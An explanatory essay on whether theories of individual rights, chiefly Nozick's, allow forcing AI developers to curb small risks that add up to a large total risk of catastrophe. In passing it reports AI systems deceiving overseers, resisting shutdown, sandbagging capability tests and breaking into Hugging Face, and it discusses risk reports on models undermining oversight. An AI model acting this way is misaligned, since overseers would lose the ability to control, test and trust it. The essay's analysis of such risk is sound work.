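# Small Risks from Many AI Developers and Theories of Individual Rights

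## Why do many small risks trouble a theory of individual rights?

Theories of individual rights hold that each person has claims against everyone else that limit what others may do to him, even for a good purpose. The best-known modern version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002), who used such rights to argue for a state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. On such a theory, one person may stop another whose act wrongs somebody. But some dangers come from many acts together, none of which would wrong anybody on its own. Advanced artificial intelligence may be such a danger, because several companies build it and each may add only a little to a substantial total chance of disaster. A believer in individual rights then has to say whether anyone may force the companies to hold back, and on what grounds.

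### The danger from AI

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies train very large models on enormous amounts of data and sell access to them, increasingly for long tasks that the systems carry out with little supervision. A catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills a very large number of people, up to everyone. The argument is simplest if one assumes that everyone dies.

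According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers fear that AI could lead to such an event in several ways. People could use a capable system to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system acting on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. AI could also improve AI faster than humans can follow, until its makers no longer control the result. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction.

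Surveys give lower figures for the near future. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median estimate was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI remains a capable assistant, the figures fall to 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The danger is also disputed. When a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction in September 2026, other AI researchers backed him and the Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

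All these numbers are guesses about something that has never happened, and they all refer to the total risk of a catastrophe from all developers taken together. One company's part in that risk may look modest. For example, if ten companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be a little under 10%.

### Rights as limits on each person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) started from the claim that every individual has rights that forbid any person or group from treating him in certain ways. Only individuals hold these rights, so humanity as a whole has none of its own, and a company has only the rights of its owners and workers.

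The rights are also negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains them as claims that others refrain from acts such as killing, assaulting or enslaving. A right to receive protection goes beyond this, and a person normally gets it only by contract. A person's right not to be killed is therefore a set of separate claims, one against every other individual. The set doesn't include a claim that the world be safe, because the person could not hold that claim against anyone in particular.

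Nozick took from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, the idea of a state of nature, an imagined condition in which people have rights but no government. In it, people may enforce their rights themselves by defending themselves, taking compensation from those who have wronged them and punishing them in proportion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, Nozick thought that people in this condition would hire private agencies to protect them, and that one agency in each territory would grow into a minimal state without anyone intending it. Such a state has no moral powers beyond those of private people, so its officials may forcibly restrain an AI company only if some private person could rightly have done the same.

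Nozick pictured a person's rights as a line drawn around him in moral space. A boundary crossing is doing to him, without his consent, what his rights forbid others to do. A boxer who agrees to a match therefore has no complaint about the punches. Nozick allowed some boundary crossings if the person who crosses pays enough compensation to leave the other no worse off than if nothing had happened. This allowance cannot cover a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

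Rights of this kind are side constraints, which means they limit what anyone may do and are not goods to be maximised. In a stock example, a mob will hang five people unless the sheriff frames an innocent man for murder. If the aim were to minimise violations of rights, the sheriff should frame the man, because one violation is fewer than five. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. On his view, the sheriff must not frame an innocent man, even if others will then do something worse.

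The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a distinction that Nozick's book lacks. An infringement is any act contrary to a right, and a violation is an infringement that is not justified. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), she illustrated this with a child who will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is out of town. Rescuers who break open the box infringe the owner's property rights, but Thomson thought they do nothing wrong and so do not violate those rights. She took the rescuers' duty to offer to pay for at least some of the damage afterwards as evidence that the owner still had those rights. She did not extend the permission to killing the owner to save the child, because the right not to be killed is far more stringent than a right over a box.

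It is unclear how stringent Nozick took rights to be. Much of his language implies that every infringement is wrong, but in a footnote he left open whether side constraints might give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Thomson criticized him for wavering. The death of all humanity would presumably count as such a horror, but the footnote gives no basis for deciding how large a chance of it is enough to override rights, or whose rights would yield.

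### A valley full of chimneys

Suppose a thousand households in a narrow valley heat their homes with coal. The smoke from one chimney thins out before anyone breathes it, but on windless winter nights the smoke from all of them fills the valley and kills some of the old people.

Suppose the smoke from many household fires in a valley harms the old people who live there. A rights theorist looking for the wrongdoer has to consider each household separately. If any one household had been the only one in the valley, its smoke wouldn't have made anyone cough, so its fire, taken by itself, crossed no one's boundary. The households had no shared plan either, since each only wanted to keep warm. If they had agreed to drive the old people out with smoke, each would have been party to a plot, and rights theorists can easily explain why that is wrong.

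Now suppose the village allows three hundred fires a night and sends a constable to put out the rest. One householder owns his house, grate and coal, and the constable cannot name anyone his fire has hurt. Putting it out by force also looks like a boundary crossing. The householder can appeal to the same rights that the old people would have invoked against anyone who poisoned them on purpose.

Like the households, each frontier developer makes its own decisions and contributes to a danger larger than its own part in it. But a chimney certainly adds smoke, while a developer adds a chance of disaster. There are also a thousand chimneys and only a handful of frontier developers, so each developer's share is far larger, and it is less obvious that this share would be harmless on its own.

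### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes down to three claims, each of which has something to be said for it.

1. People may use force only against someone whose own act, judged apart from what others independently do, violates a right.
2. No developer's act, judged in that way, violates a right.
3. People may force some developer to cut its risk so that the total falls.

If people may force a developer to cut its risk, as claim (3) allows, then under claim (1) that developer's own act must violate a right. But under claim (2), no developer's act violates a right. Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three.

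The appeal of claim (1) is that nobody should lose his liberty because of what strangers choose to do. Rabinowitz, in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1977), found a similar principle in Nozick's treatment of risk and called it the independence principle, while granting that Nozick never explicitly accepted it. Claim (1) covers only people who act independently, which people who have agreed to coordinate do not. A company that signs a contract to limit its risks and then breaks it has wronged the other parties by its own act, so force against it is consistent with claim (1). The problem arises only with developers that have made no such agreement.

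One of Nozick's examples suggests that claim (1) is slightly too strict. Someone throws an innocent man down a well, and he will crush you at the bottom. Nozick asked whether you may destroy the falling man with a ray gun. He did not settle the case in detail, but he held that a ban on aggression does not rule out defensive force against a person who is a threat through no fault of his own. The falling man has violated nobody's rights. A defender of claim (1) can add an exception for such people without much loss, because the falling man is the whole threat to you. The exception does not cover a household whose smoke would be harmless alone, because that household is not the whole threat.

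Ordinary life supports claim (2), since people constantly expose strangers to small risks without wronging them. Many people will find claim (3) hard to give up when everyone's life is at stake, and the village's limit on fires seems reasonable to most people who hear of it.

There are three ways out:

- **Deny claim (2).** At least one developer does violate rights by its own act, perhaps because even a small chance of killing everyone is too much to impose on people who have not agreed to it. The developer is then a wrongdoer of the familiar kind, and others may stop it as they might stop a man firing a gun in a crowd. Whoever takes this way has to explain how small a risk must be before it wrongs nobody.
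- **Deny claim (1).** People may sometimes use force against a person because of what his act amounts to together with the acts of others, or because the need is great enough to justify infringing his rights. Thomson's locked box is a precedent of sorts, since the owner of the drug had done nothing wrong. The cost is that some of the protection which rights gave to the harmless individual has gone, and its defender has to say how much is left.
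- **Accept that nobody may be stopped.** Persuasion, boycotts and voluntary agreements remain available, but force does not. On this answer the first moment at which anyone could rightly use force against a developer may come when a catastrophe is already under way.

### Why not simply add up the consequences?

A utilitarian judges acts and policies by the total good and harm they cause, so he has no reason to accept claim (1) and avoids the contradiction. He compares the valley with a thousand fires to the valley with three hundred, weighs the cold evenings against the deaths, and prefers whichever is better overall. With AI, he would weigh the reduction in total risk against the benefits that a restriction would delay or prevent. He can support a restriction without showing that anyone has done wrong. He still faces a puzzle about what a single household ought to do when its fire makes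 no detectable difference, but the village can set its limit without solving that puzzle.

Rights theorists reject this method because in other cases it would permit sacrificing one person to save others. Thomson imagined a villain who will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Five deaths are worse than one, and counting rights violations as extra harms does not change the result, since five violations are also more than one. Yet most people agree that you may not kill Charles. Nozick's explanation was that persons are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers now for his own later gain. Charles would get nothing back for being sacrificed, and there is no larger being called society that suffers his loss and enjoys the benefit.

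This argument is incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a utilitarian need not believe in any such larger being. He can hold that it is rational to reduce harm wherever it falls, and treat the visit to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. Nozick has to reply that harms and benefits add up within a life but never across lives. Even that shows only that no one has to sacrifice himself for others. Nozick must also show that imposing the sacrifice on someone wrongs him, and according to the entry, his case for this is suggestive but not compelling. The defense of rights therefore depends heavily on cases like that of Charles, where we are more confident of the judgment than of any theory behind it.

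Those cases do not establish claim (1). Thomson agreed with Nozick that a greater total of good does not by itself justify an act, but she still denied that all rights are absolute. Also, the innocent man in the sheriff's town contributes nothing to the danger that his punishment would avert, while the householder in the valley produces some of the smoke that the old people breathe.

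## How do separate developers' risks combine?

A developer's stand-alone risk is the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe. Suppose that n developers each have the same stand-alone risk p, and that the risks are independent, so that news of one developer's failure would not change the odds for any other. Each developer avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is

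1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have a 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is 4.9%, and for twenty developers it is 9.5%. These figures are slightly below 5% and 10% because simple addition double-counts cases in which two developers' systems would each have caused a catastrophe. If the developers' risks differ, the combined risk is 1 minus the product of their individual chances of avoiding a catastrophe.

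The formula also applies to a series of releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warned against applying such a figure to one model at a time. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, it may presumably take another with GPT-6, and its rivals may do the same with their own models. If these risks are independent, the probability of extinction passes one half at the thirty-fifth release. A percentage therefore means little unless we know whether it covers a release, a year or a company's whole future. In the examples below, it covers everything a developer does over five years.

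### Stand-alone risk and increment

A developer's increment is the total risk with that developer minus the total risk without it. When risks are independent, the increment is almost the same as the stand-alone risk. For example, if nine developers each have a 0.5% risk, the total is 4.4%, and a tenth developer with the same risk raises it to 4.9%, an increment of a little under half a percentage point.

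Claim (1) in the previous section requires us to judge a developer's act apart from what others independently do. The stand-alone risk comes close to meeting this requirement, but the increment doesn't, because it depends on how many other developers there are and how they behave. When risks are not independent, the two can differ greatly, as the table shows for ten developers.

| How the risks are related | Stand-alone risk of the tenth developer | Total risk with ten | Increment of the tenth |
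|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.5 points |
| Shared cause | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Threshold at eight developers | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| Race | 0.5% | 5.7% | 1.3 points |

In the second row, all ten developers rely on the same safety method. There is a 0.5% chance that the method has a fatal flaw, and if it does, any one developer's systems are enough to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.5% whether there is one developer or a hundred. Closing nine of the ten companies would not reduce it. The risk disappears only if all ten close or somebody repairs the method.

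Developers may share such a flaw. Häggström noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use similar frameworks to test models for dangerous abilities before release. He argued that these tests will stop working once a model can deceive its testers, for instance by pretending to be less capable than it is. A model that could defeat one company's tests might well defeat the others'.

Most real cases would probably lie between full independence and a single shared cause. If half of each developer's 0.5% risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk from ten developers would be about 2.7%, and each would add about 0.24 percentage points. Whatever the mixture, as long as any catastrophe would come from at least one developer's own systems, the total can't be lower than the largest stand-alone risk or higher than the sum of them all. For these ten developers, that range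 is 0.5% to 5%.

The case in the third row doesn't meet that condition, because the harm comes only from many systems together. Suppose that governments and companies can keep watch over the systems of seven developers but lose track once there are eight, which creates a 4% chance of catastrophe. With ten developers, any one could leave and the total risk would still be 4%, so each has an increment of zero. With exactly eight, the risk would disappear if any one left, so each has an increment of 4 percentage points, and the increments add up to eight times the total risk. The valley full of chimneys is a similar case, since the smoke kills only when there is enough of it.

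In a race, a new developer makes the others less careful. Suppose nine developers each have a risk of 0.5%, for a total risk of 4.4%. A tenth enters, also at 0.5%, and the nine cut their testing short to stay ahead of it, which raises their risks to 0.6% each. The total is now 5.7%. The tenth developer's entry has added 1.3 percentage points, although its stand-alone risk is only 0.5%. Most of the increase comes from the other nine testing less.

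A race can also make a developer's increment negative. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Suppose that ten developers each impose a risk of 0.5%. One leaves, and without its example and its safety research, the risk from each of the other nine rises to 0.6%. The total rises from 4.9% to 5.3%, so the increment of the developer that left was about −0.4 points. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and even if the numbers were right, they might not excuse the risk that its own systems impose.

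Anthropic changed its policy because of this reasoning, in effect moving from a standard based on stand-alone risk towards one based on total risk. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since the third version, first issued in February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

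Finally, society may react to early failures. Suppose ten developers each impose a 0.5% risk in each of two successive periods. If nothing changes, the total risk over both periods is 9.5%, the same as for twenty developers in one period. But if a serious accident in the first period frightens governments into halving every developer's risk in the second, the total falls to 7.2%. One developer's accident then reduces the risk from the others. Only an accident that people survive can have this effect, and there may not be one before a catastrophe.

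There are signs that developers learn from each other's failures. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the incident left Anthropic less confident that its own models would avoid severe misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers never intended.

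### How many frontier developers are there?

The number of developers depends on how close to the most capable level a company has to be. A narrow count includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Häggström also included DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among those whose releases add to the total risk. If three independent developers each posed a 0.5% risk, the total would be 1.5%, less than a third of the figure for ten.

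DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and then run or alter the model. This makes the count even harder. Once many people have copies, closing the company doesn't remove its models, so the risk that a regulator could still prevent may be much smaller than the risk the company created. If somebody else removes a model's safeguards, it is also unclear whose stand-alone risk has gone up.

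Anthropic has proposed that outside bodies decide which developers must provide analyses of their risks, and that these bodies try to spare smaller companies the burden. A regulator would have to set a cutoff, and a company just below it would still add to the total risk.

### How large are the risks?

The figure of 0.5% is only an example, and developers tend to describe their risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic grades its claims about misalignment with phrases such as "low", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". In February it had put the overall risk from sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating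 for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". One reader might take "low" to mean 0.05% and another 5%. If ten independent developers each had a "low" risk, the total would be about 0.5% on the first reading and 40% on the second.

According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic divided misalignment risk by whether it had already seen the misalignment or might have missed it, and by whether the misalignment occurred in nearly all situations or only a few. For each kind it asked, roughly, how likely the problem was, how much harm it would do and how likely safeguards were to fail. It then argued that at least one of these factors was low in every case.

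Several of those ratings all assume that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. If that is wrong, the company may have underestimated both the chance of hidden misalignment and the chance that its safeguards fail. The factors would then share a cause, and multiplying them as if they were independent would understate the risk. Anthropic also considered whether its models might undermine research at other AI developers. If they did, a failure at one company could cause a failure at another, so the companies' risks would not be independent either.

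METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but redacted nothing.

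METR had access to a good deal of other private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews support a low estimate of the risk from one developer at one time, but they give less reason to expect the risk to stay low. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, general progress in AI would raise the risk at every developer at once.

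Other industries have stricter ways of establishing that a risk is small. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described them as something to work towards, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

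Experts have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts judged how severe the risks in their own fields would be from late 2025 to late 2030 by dividing their confidence among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

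Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% from competition between developers. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions instead, they put the first two at 12% and the third at 7%. The drop for competition gives some support to the idea of a race, though it is based on expert opinion rather than measurements of developers' behavior.

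These percentages don't directly measure the risk from any single developer, and they can't simply be combined. If eighteen risks of 10% were independent, the chance that at least one of them came about would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warned against combining the estimates this way, because they had not asked about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. One event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, could count under several headings.

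Their definition of catastrophe is also much wider than human extinction, since it includes financial losses that kill nobody. Forecasters in tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Häggström judged the risk of extinction from AI to be well into double-digit percentages.

If developers' risks are equal and independent, each developer's risk can be calculated from the total. The higher of the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians for 2030 is 1%, which comes to about 0.2% for each of five developers. A total of 10% would come to 2.1% each. So 0.5% each lies within the range of informed guesses, but the true figure could be several times larger or many times smaller.

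Even a 0.5% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Häggström calculated that a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. He gave this serious weight but did not treat it as decisive, because theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms. That doubt has little force at 0.5%, which is a much larger probability.

### Comparison with limits on industrial hazards

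Governments already limit the risks that industry may impose on the public. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as generally intolerable for workers. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

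A yearly limit can't be compared directly with a one-off risk. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe gives each person a 0.5% chance of dying in it. Spread evenly over five years, this is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or ten times the limit for the public. The same risk would be fifty times the limit if it all fell in one year, and almost exactly at the limit if it were spread over fifty years.

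The regulator is also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills fifty or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A developer with a 0.5% risk over five years imposes a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times that limit, and the event would kill everyone. The criterion wasn't designed for extinction, and a regulator who extended it to cover extinction would presumably demand a much lower probability.

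The difference between these two kinds of limit matters for the Delphi results. Saeri and colleagues wrote that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But if the catastrophe killed a million people at random, each person's chance of dying in it over the five years would be only about 1 in 80,000, well below the limit for individuals. The case for calling it intolerable therefore depends on how many people would die together. In the example where everyone dies, a 0.5% risk exceeds both limits.

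These limits were set for separate hazards, so the total risk can exceed them even when each hazard stays within them. Ten independent developers that each imposed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would together expose everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most the regulator generally tolerates for people who work with the danger.

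## What did Nozick say about risks that add up?

Nozick wrote about risks that add up in three short passages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Two are in chapter 4, *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, and the third opens chapter 5. In chapter 4 he tried to work out which boundary crossings people may forbid outright and which they must allow as long as the person who crosses pays for the damage. Part of his answer was that people fear some acts, such as assault, even when they know they will receive full compensation, and that this general fear is a reason to forbid those acts.

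### Acts too small to frighten anyone

Nozick pointed out that an act may carry too low a chance of harm to worry anyone, but people may still fear a large number of such acts because the combined chance of harm is significant. If different people do them, no one person is responsible for the fear, because any one act alone would cause no fear and removing it would probably not reduce the fear people already have.

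The argument from fear supports forbidding these acts as a whole, but Nozick did not conclude that people may forbid each of them. He thought a ban on every one would be "unnecessarily stringent", because some of the acts could go ahead without ill effect. In an endnote he added that such a ban would cover a very wide range of acts, since a great many slightly risky acts could contribute to a frightening total if enough people did them.

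Somebody therefore has to choose which acts may continue. Nozick mentioned taxing each act, or having society decide which acts are valuable enough to permit and forbid the rest until the danger is small enough. For example, a railway may expose a passer-by to the same chance of death as a stranger who plays Russian roulette on him with a many-chambered gun. Under the second method, a society might allow the trains and forbid the game because trains are useful. The passer-by's protection would then depend partly on how much other people gain from endangering him, which is awkward for a theory of side constraints.

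Both methods also need a central body, and a state of nature has no body able or entitled to make these decisions. Nozick thought the problem would be smaller if an invisible hand could keep the total risk down, meaning a process in which people pursuing their own ends produce an overall result that none of them planned. He admitted that nobody had described such a process or shown how it would arise. Liability insurance is one candidate, since insurers discourage riskier work by charging more for it. But insurers have no reason to charge for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make a claim.

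### The missing line between safe and dangerous

Nozick then asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation of them. He considered a single cutoff for all harms, and then a cutoff that is lower for worse harms. In its neatest form, the second proposal is that an act violates a person's rights if

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ v

where v is a fixed value, the same for all acts. The left-hand side is the expected harm to that person.

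It is hard to choose v because the natural-rights tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain, so it has none to apply to harms that are only possible. The tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If v is the smallest certain harm that violates a right, it can therefore be no more than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has the same expected harm as the theft of a penny, so a line that low would forbid many acts that nobody objects to. If we raise v to $100, stealing $50 no longer violates anyone's rights. Nozick found it hard to imagine how the tradition could draw the line in a principled way.

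His objection is strongest against very small risks. On the same valuation, a 0.5% chance of death comes to $50,000, but a one-in-a-million chance comes to $10, and people could reasonably disagree about whether imposing so small a risk violates a right.

In a footnote, Nozick suggested that it might be a mistake to ask for a threshold probability above which a risky act is forbidden. Probabilities run continuously from 0 to 1, so any threshold in between is likely to look arbitrary. A better theory might start from a different consideration, such as whether the people at risk also share in the benefits (the example is not his). It might then forbid one act and permit another with a higher expected harm. He said nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

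Without a line between permissible and impermissible risks, Nozick saw three ways to treat a risky act in a state of nature: forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates those he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Paying only the victims is much simpler, but he thought risks of death were the hardest case because money cannot make up for dying. He suggested that people could sell a company the right to the payment due on their death, and so get some of the money while alive.

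No one could be compensated after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so a developer would have to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. If people valued their lives at $1 million on average, a 0.5% risk would cost the developer $5,000 per person, or $40 trillion for the world's eight billion people. No company could pay that, so the remaining option is to forbid the act, if one developer's risk is serious enough to count at all.

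### Pollution from many sources

Nozick's discussion of pollution is the part of the book closest to the example of smoke in the valley. He used "pollution" to mean dumping harmful effects on other people's property, which for him included their lungs. He thought a society should permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and that those who benefit should compensate the victims. For instance, airlines might pay to soundproof houses near an airport and then compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value.

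Ordinary lawsuits can achieve this when each victim suffers a large loss, but not when a polluter does a little damage to many people. Nozick imagined a polluter who costs each person in the United States twenty cents. In 1974 the total would have been more than $40 million, but nobody would go to court over twenty cents. If a thousand polluters did the same, each person would lose $200, and it still wouldn't be worth suing any one of them.

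Nozick proposed letting any lawyer sue a polluter on behalf of the whole public. The lawyer would pay a share of the proceeds to everyone who asked for it and keep what nobody claimed. Other firms might charge people a yearly fee to collect all the pollution payments due to them. Nozick blamed pollution on the cost of enforcing property rights rather than on private property itself, which people often blame. He offered the scheme only to show that some such arrangement could plausibly work.

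In a footnote, Nozick discussed a rival proposal by J. H. Dales to let people buy and sell rights to pollute in specified amounts. Nozick called it elegant but regretted that someone would have to decide centrally how much pollution to allow. A risk ceiling, a maximum for the total risk from all AI developers, would require the same sort of decision.

Group lawsuits make it cheaper to enforce rights that people already have. They work in the twenty-cent example because each polluter has done a little damage to every member of the public, and a court can add up the damage. In the valley, one household's smoke would harm nobody on its own, so combining a thousand clients' claims against that household would still produce no damages. A suit against an AI developer would also have to come before the catastrophe, so the court would have to decide whether exposing people to a small risk wrongs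 them. Nozick could not say where to draw the line between risks that wrong people and risks that don't.

### Many independents

Nozick returned to the subject when he explained how a state could arise from private protection agencies. Some people, whom he called independents, would refuse to hire an agency and would go on punishing those who wronged them. An independent who judges guilt by reading tea leaves will often punish the innocent, and anyone may stop him in self-defense. But suppose there are many independents, each only slightly unreliable.

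For example, a hundred independents might each have a 0.1% chance of wrongly punishing you in a given year. If these chances are unrelated, your total risk is about 9.5%. If 5% is the most risk people can bear without alarm, then 51 of the independents could carry on and 49 would have to stop.

Nozick wrote that in such a situation others "would be entitled to group together and prohibit the totality". But later in the same paragraph he denied that any person or group may choose which independents can continue. He argued that a protective association has only the rights that its members transfer to it, and that "no new rights and powers arise" when people combine. Two neighbours who each own half a field may together open a path across all of it, but only because each may open his own half. Nozick considered whether individuals might have rights that depend on a vote, such as a right to do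 something if 51% of the others agree. Such rights would let a group do what none of its members could do alone, but he held that nobody has them.

Nozick had a particular reason to deny that people gain new rights by forming a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took up his project after meeting the economist Murray Rothbard, a champion of "individualist anarchism" who argued that even a minimal state violates rights. An anarchist of this kind denies that officials may do what private people may not. If Nozick had allowed new rights to appear whenever enough people formed a group, he would have assumed what the anarchist disputes.

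But then it is hard to see where the right to prohibit the totality comes from. If groups have only the rights of their members, someone must already have had a right to stop particular independents. Yet each independent poses too little danger for anyone to have that right against him. Perhaps Nozick meant that the group may order the independents to reduce the total danger and let them decide how. But if they ignore the order, the group can enforce it only by using force on particular people, which means choosing among them. Or perhaps he meant that the group may stop all hundred. He had called that kind of ban too strict fifteen pages earlier, and it would still require a right against each independent.

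More likely, Nozick began with what most people would expect, a right to end the danger, and then found that nobody could exercise it under his theory. He did not say he was withdrawing the claim, so people who want to restrict AI developers can quote the first half of the paragraph, while opponents of restrictions can quote the second.

Nozick did allow the independents to solve the problem by agreement. They might draw lots for a limited number of permits to go on punishing, and perhaps let the winners sell them. This creates no new rights, because everyone who gives something up has consented. But each independent does better by staying out of the agreement. Suppose 99 of them join and issue 45 permits, to leave a safety margin. The hundredth keeps punishing without a permit, and with 46 people active the total risk is still below 5%.

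Now suppose they issue all 51 permits. The holdout brings the total to about 5.07%, just over the limit, but the total would fall back below it if any one permit holder stopped. Nozick asked what grounds there could be for prohibiting the holdout's activities in particular. He rejected the principle of fairness, so he could not give the natural answer, which is that the others have accepted limits and the holdout benefits from their restraint.

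He also argued that a contract that needs nearly everyone to join will serve its purpose whether or not a given individual joins. This is plausible for a hundred independents but not for five AI developers. If the five pose equal risks and one refuses to join, about a fifth of the total risk lies outside the agreement. The other four may then decide that limiting themselves is pointless, so the holdout cannot rely on their restraint. They could also agree to sign only if all five do, which is far easier to arrange among five companies than among thousands of households. Even so, if one company is willing to let the agreement fail, nobody may force it to sign.

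### Rabinowitz's two principles

Rabinowitz named this difficulty the problem of cumulative risk. It arises when many people's independent acts together expose someone to a risk so great that no single person would be allowed to impose it, but none of the acts is serious enough by itself to justify interference. He had in mind "nonaggressive" acts, roughly those that people do for legitimate purposes, such as driving or running a factory. If ten developers each impose a 0.5% risk, the total of 4.9% is probably more than any one of them would be allowed to impose. Whether the case fits Rabinowitz's definition then depends on whether 0.5% is already too much for one company to impose.

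One solution would be to give each person a right not to face a total risk above some level, and to let him enforce rules that stop others from exceeding it. Rabinowitz thought Nozick had three reasons to reject this, two of which come from principles Rabinowitz found in Nozick's book.

The force principle is that a group or a state may use force only where one person alone in a state of nature may. It is hard to believe that a lone individual may issue laws to all his neighbours and enforce them. The independence principle, which resembles claim (1), is that an act must be serious enough on its own to justify force. An independent who takes advantage of other people's restraint still counts as acting independently, even if he has planned around what they will do, because he has made no agreement with them. The third reason is that such a rule requires comparing the social value of different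 risky acts, and Nozick seemed to think there was no principled way to do so.

According to Rabinowitz, the two principles together express the individualism that is essential to libertarianism. The force principle gives rights to use force only to individuals, and the independence principle limits those rights to use against individuals for what each has done himself. A restriction on a whole industry could violate the first principle if officials claimed a power that no private person has, or the second if they treated a company as if it were responsible for the industry's total risk.

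In his 1978 doctoral thesis, which Judith Jarvis Thomson supervised, Rabinowitz revised part of this analysis. He now thought that a right against excessive total risk was compatible with the force principle and conflicted only with the independence principle. A person who issues a rule against such risk is protecting only himself, so it is at least plausible that he could issue it alone.

His earlier view seems stronger for AI, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone at once. If each person could make his own rule, one person's rule might close the first developer and another's the second. Developers that had to obey every rule might all have to close, even if closing one would have been enough. But in both versions of his analysis, the right conflicts with the independence principle, so anyone who wants to force independent developers to respect a risk ceiling must give up or limit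 that principle.

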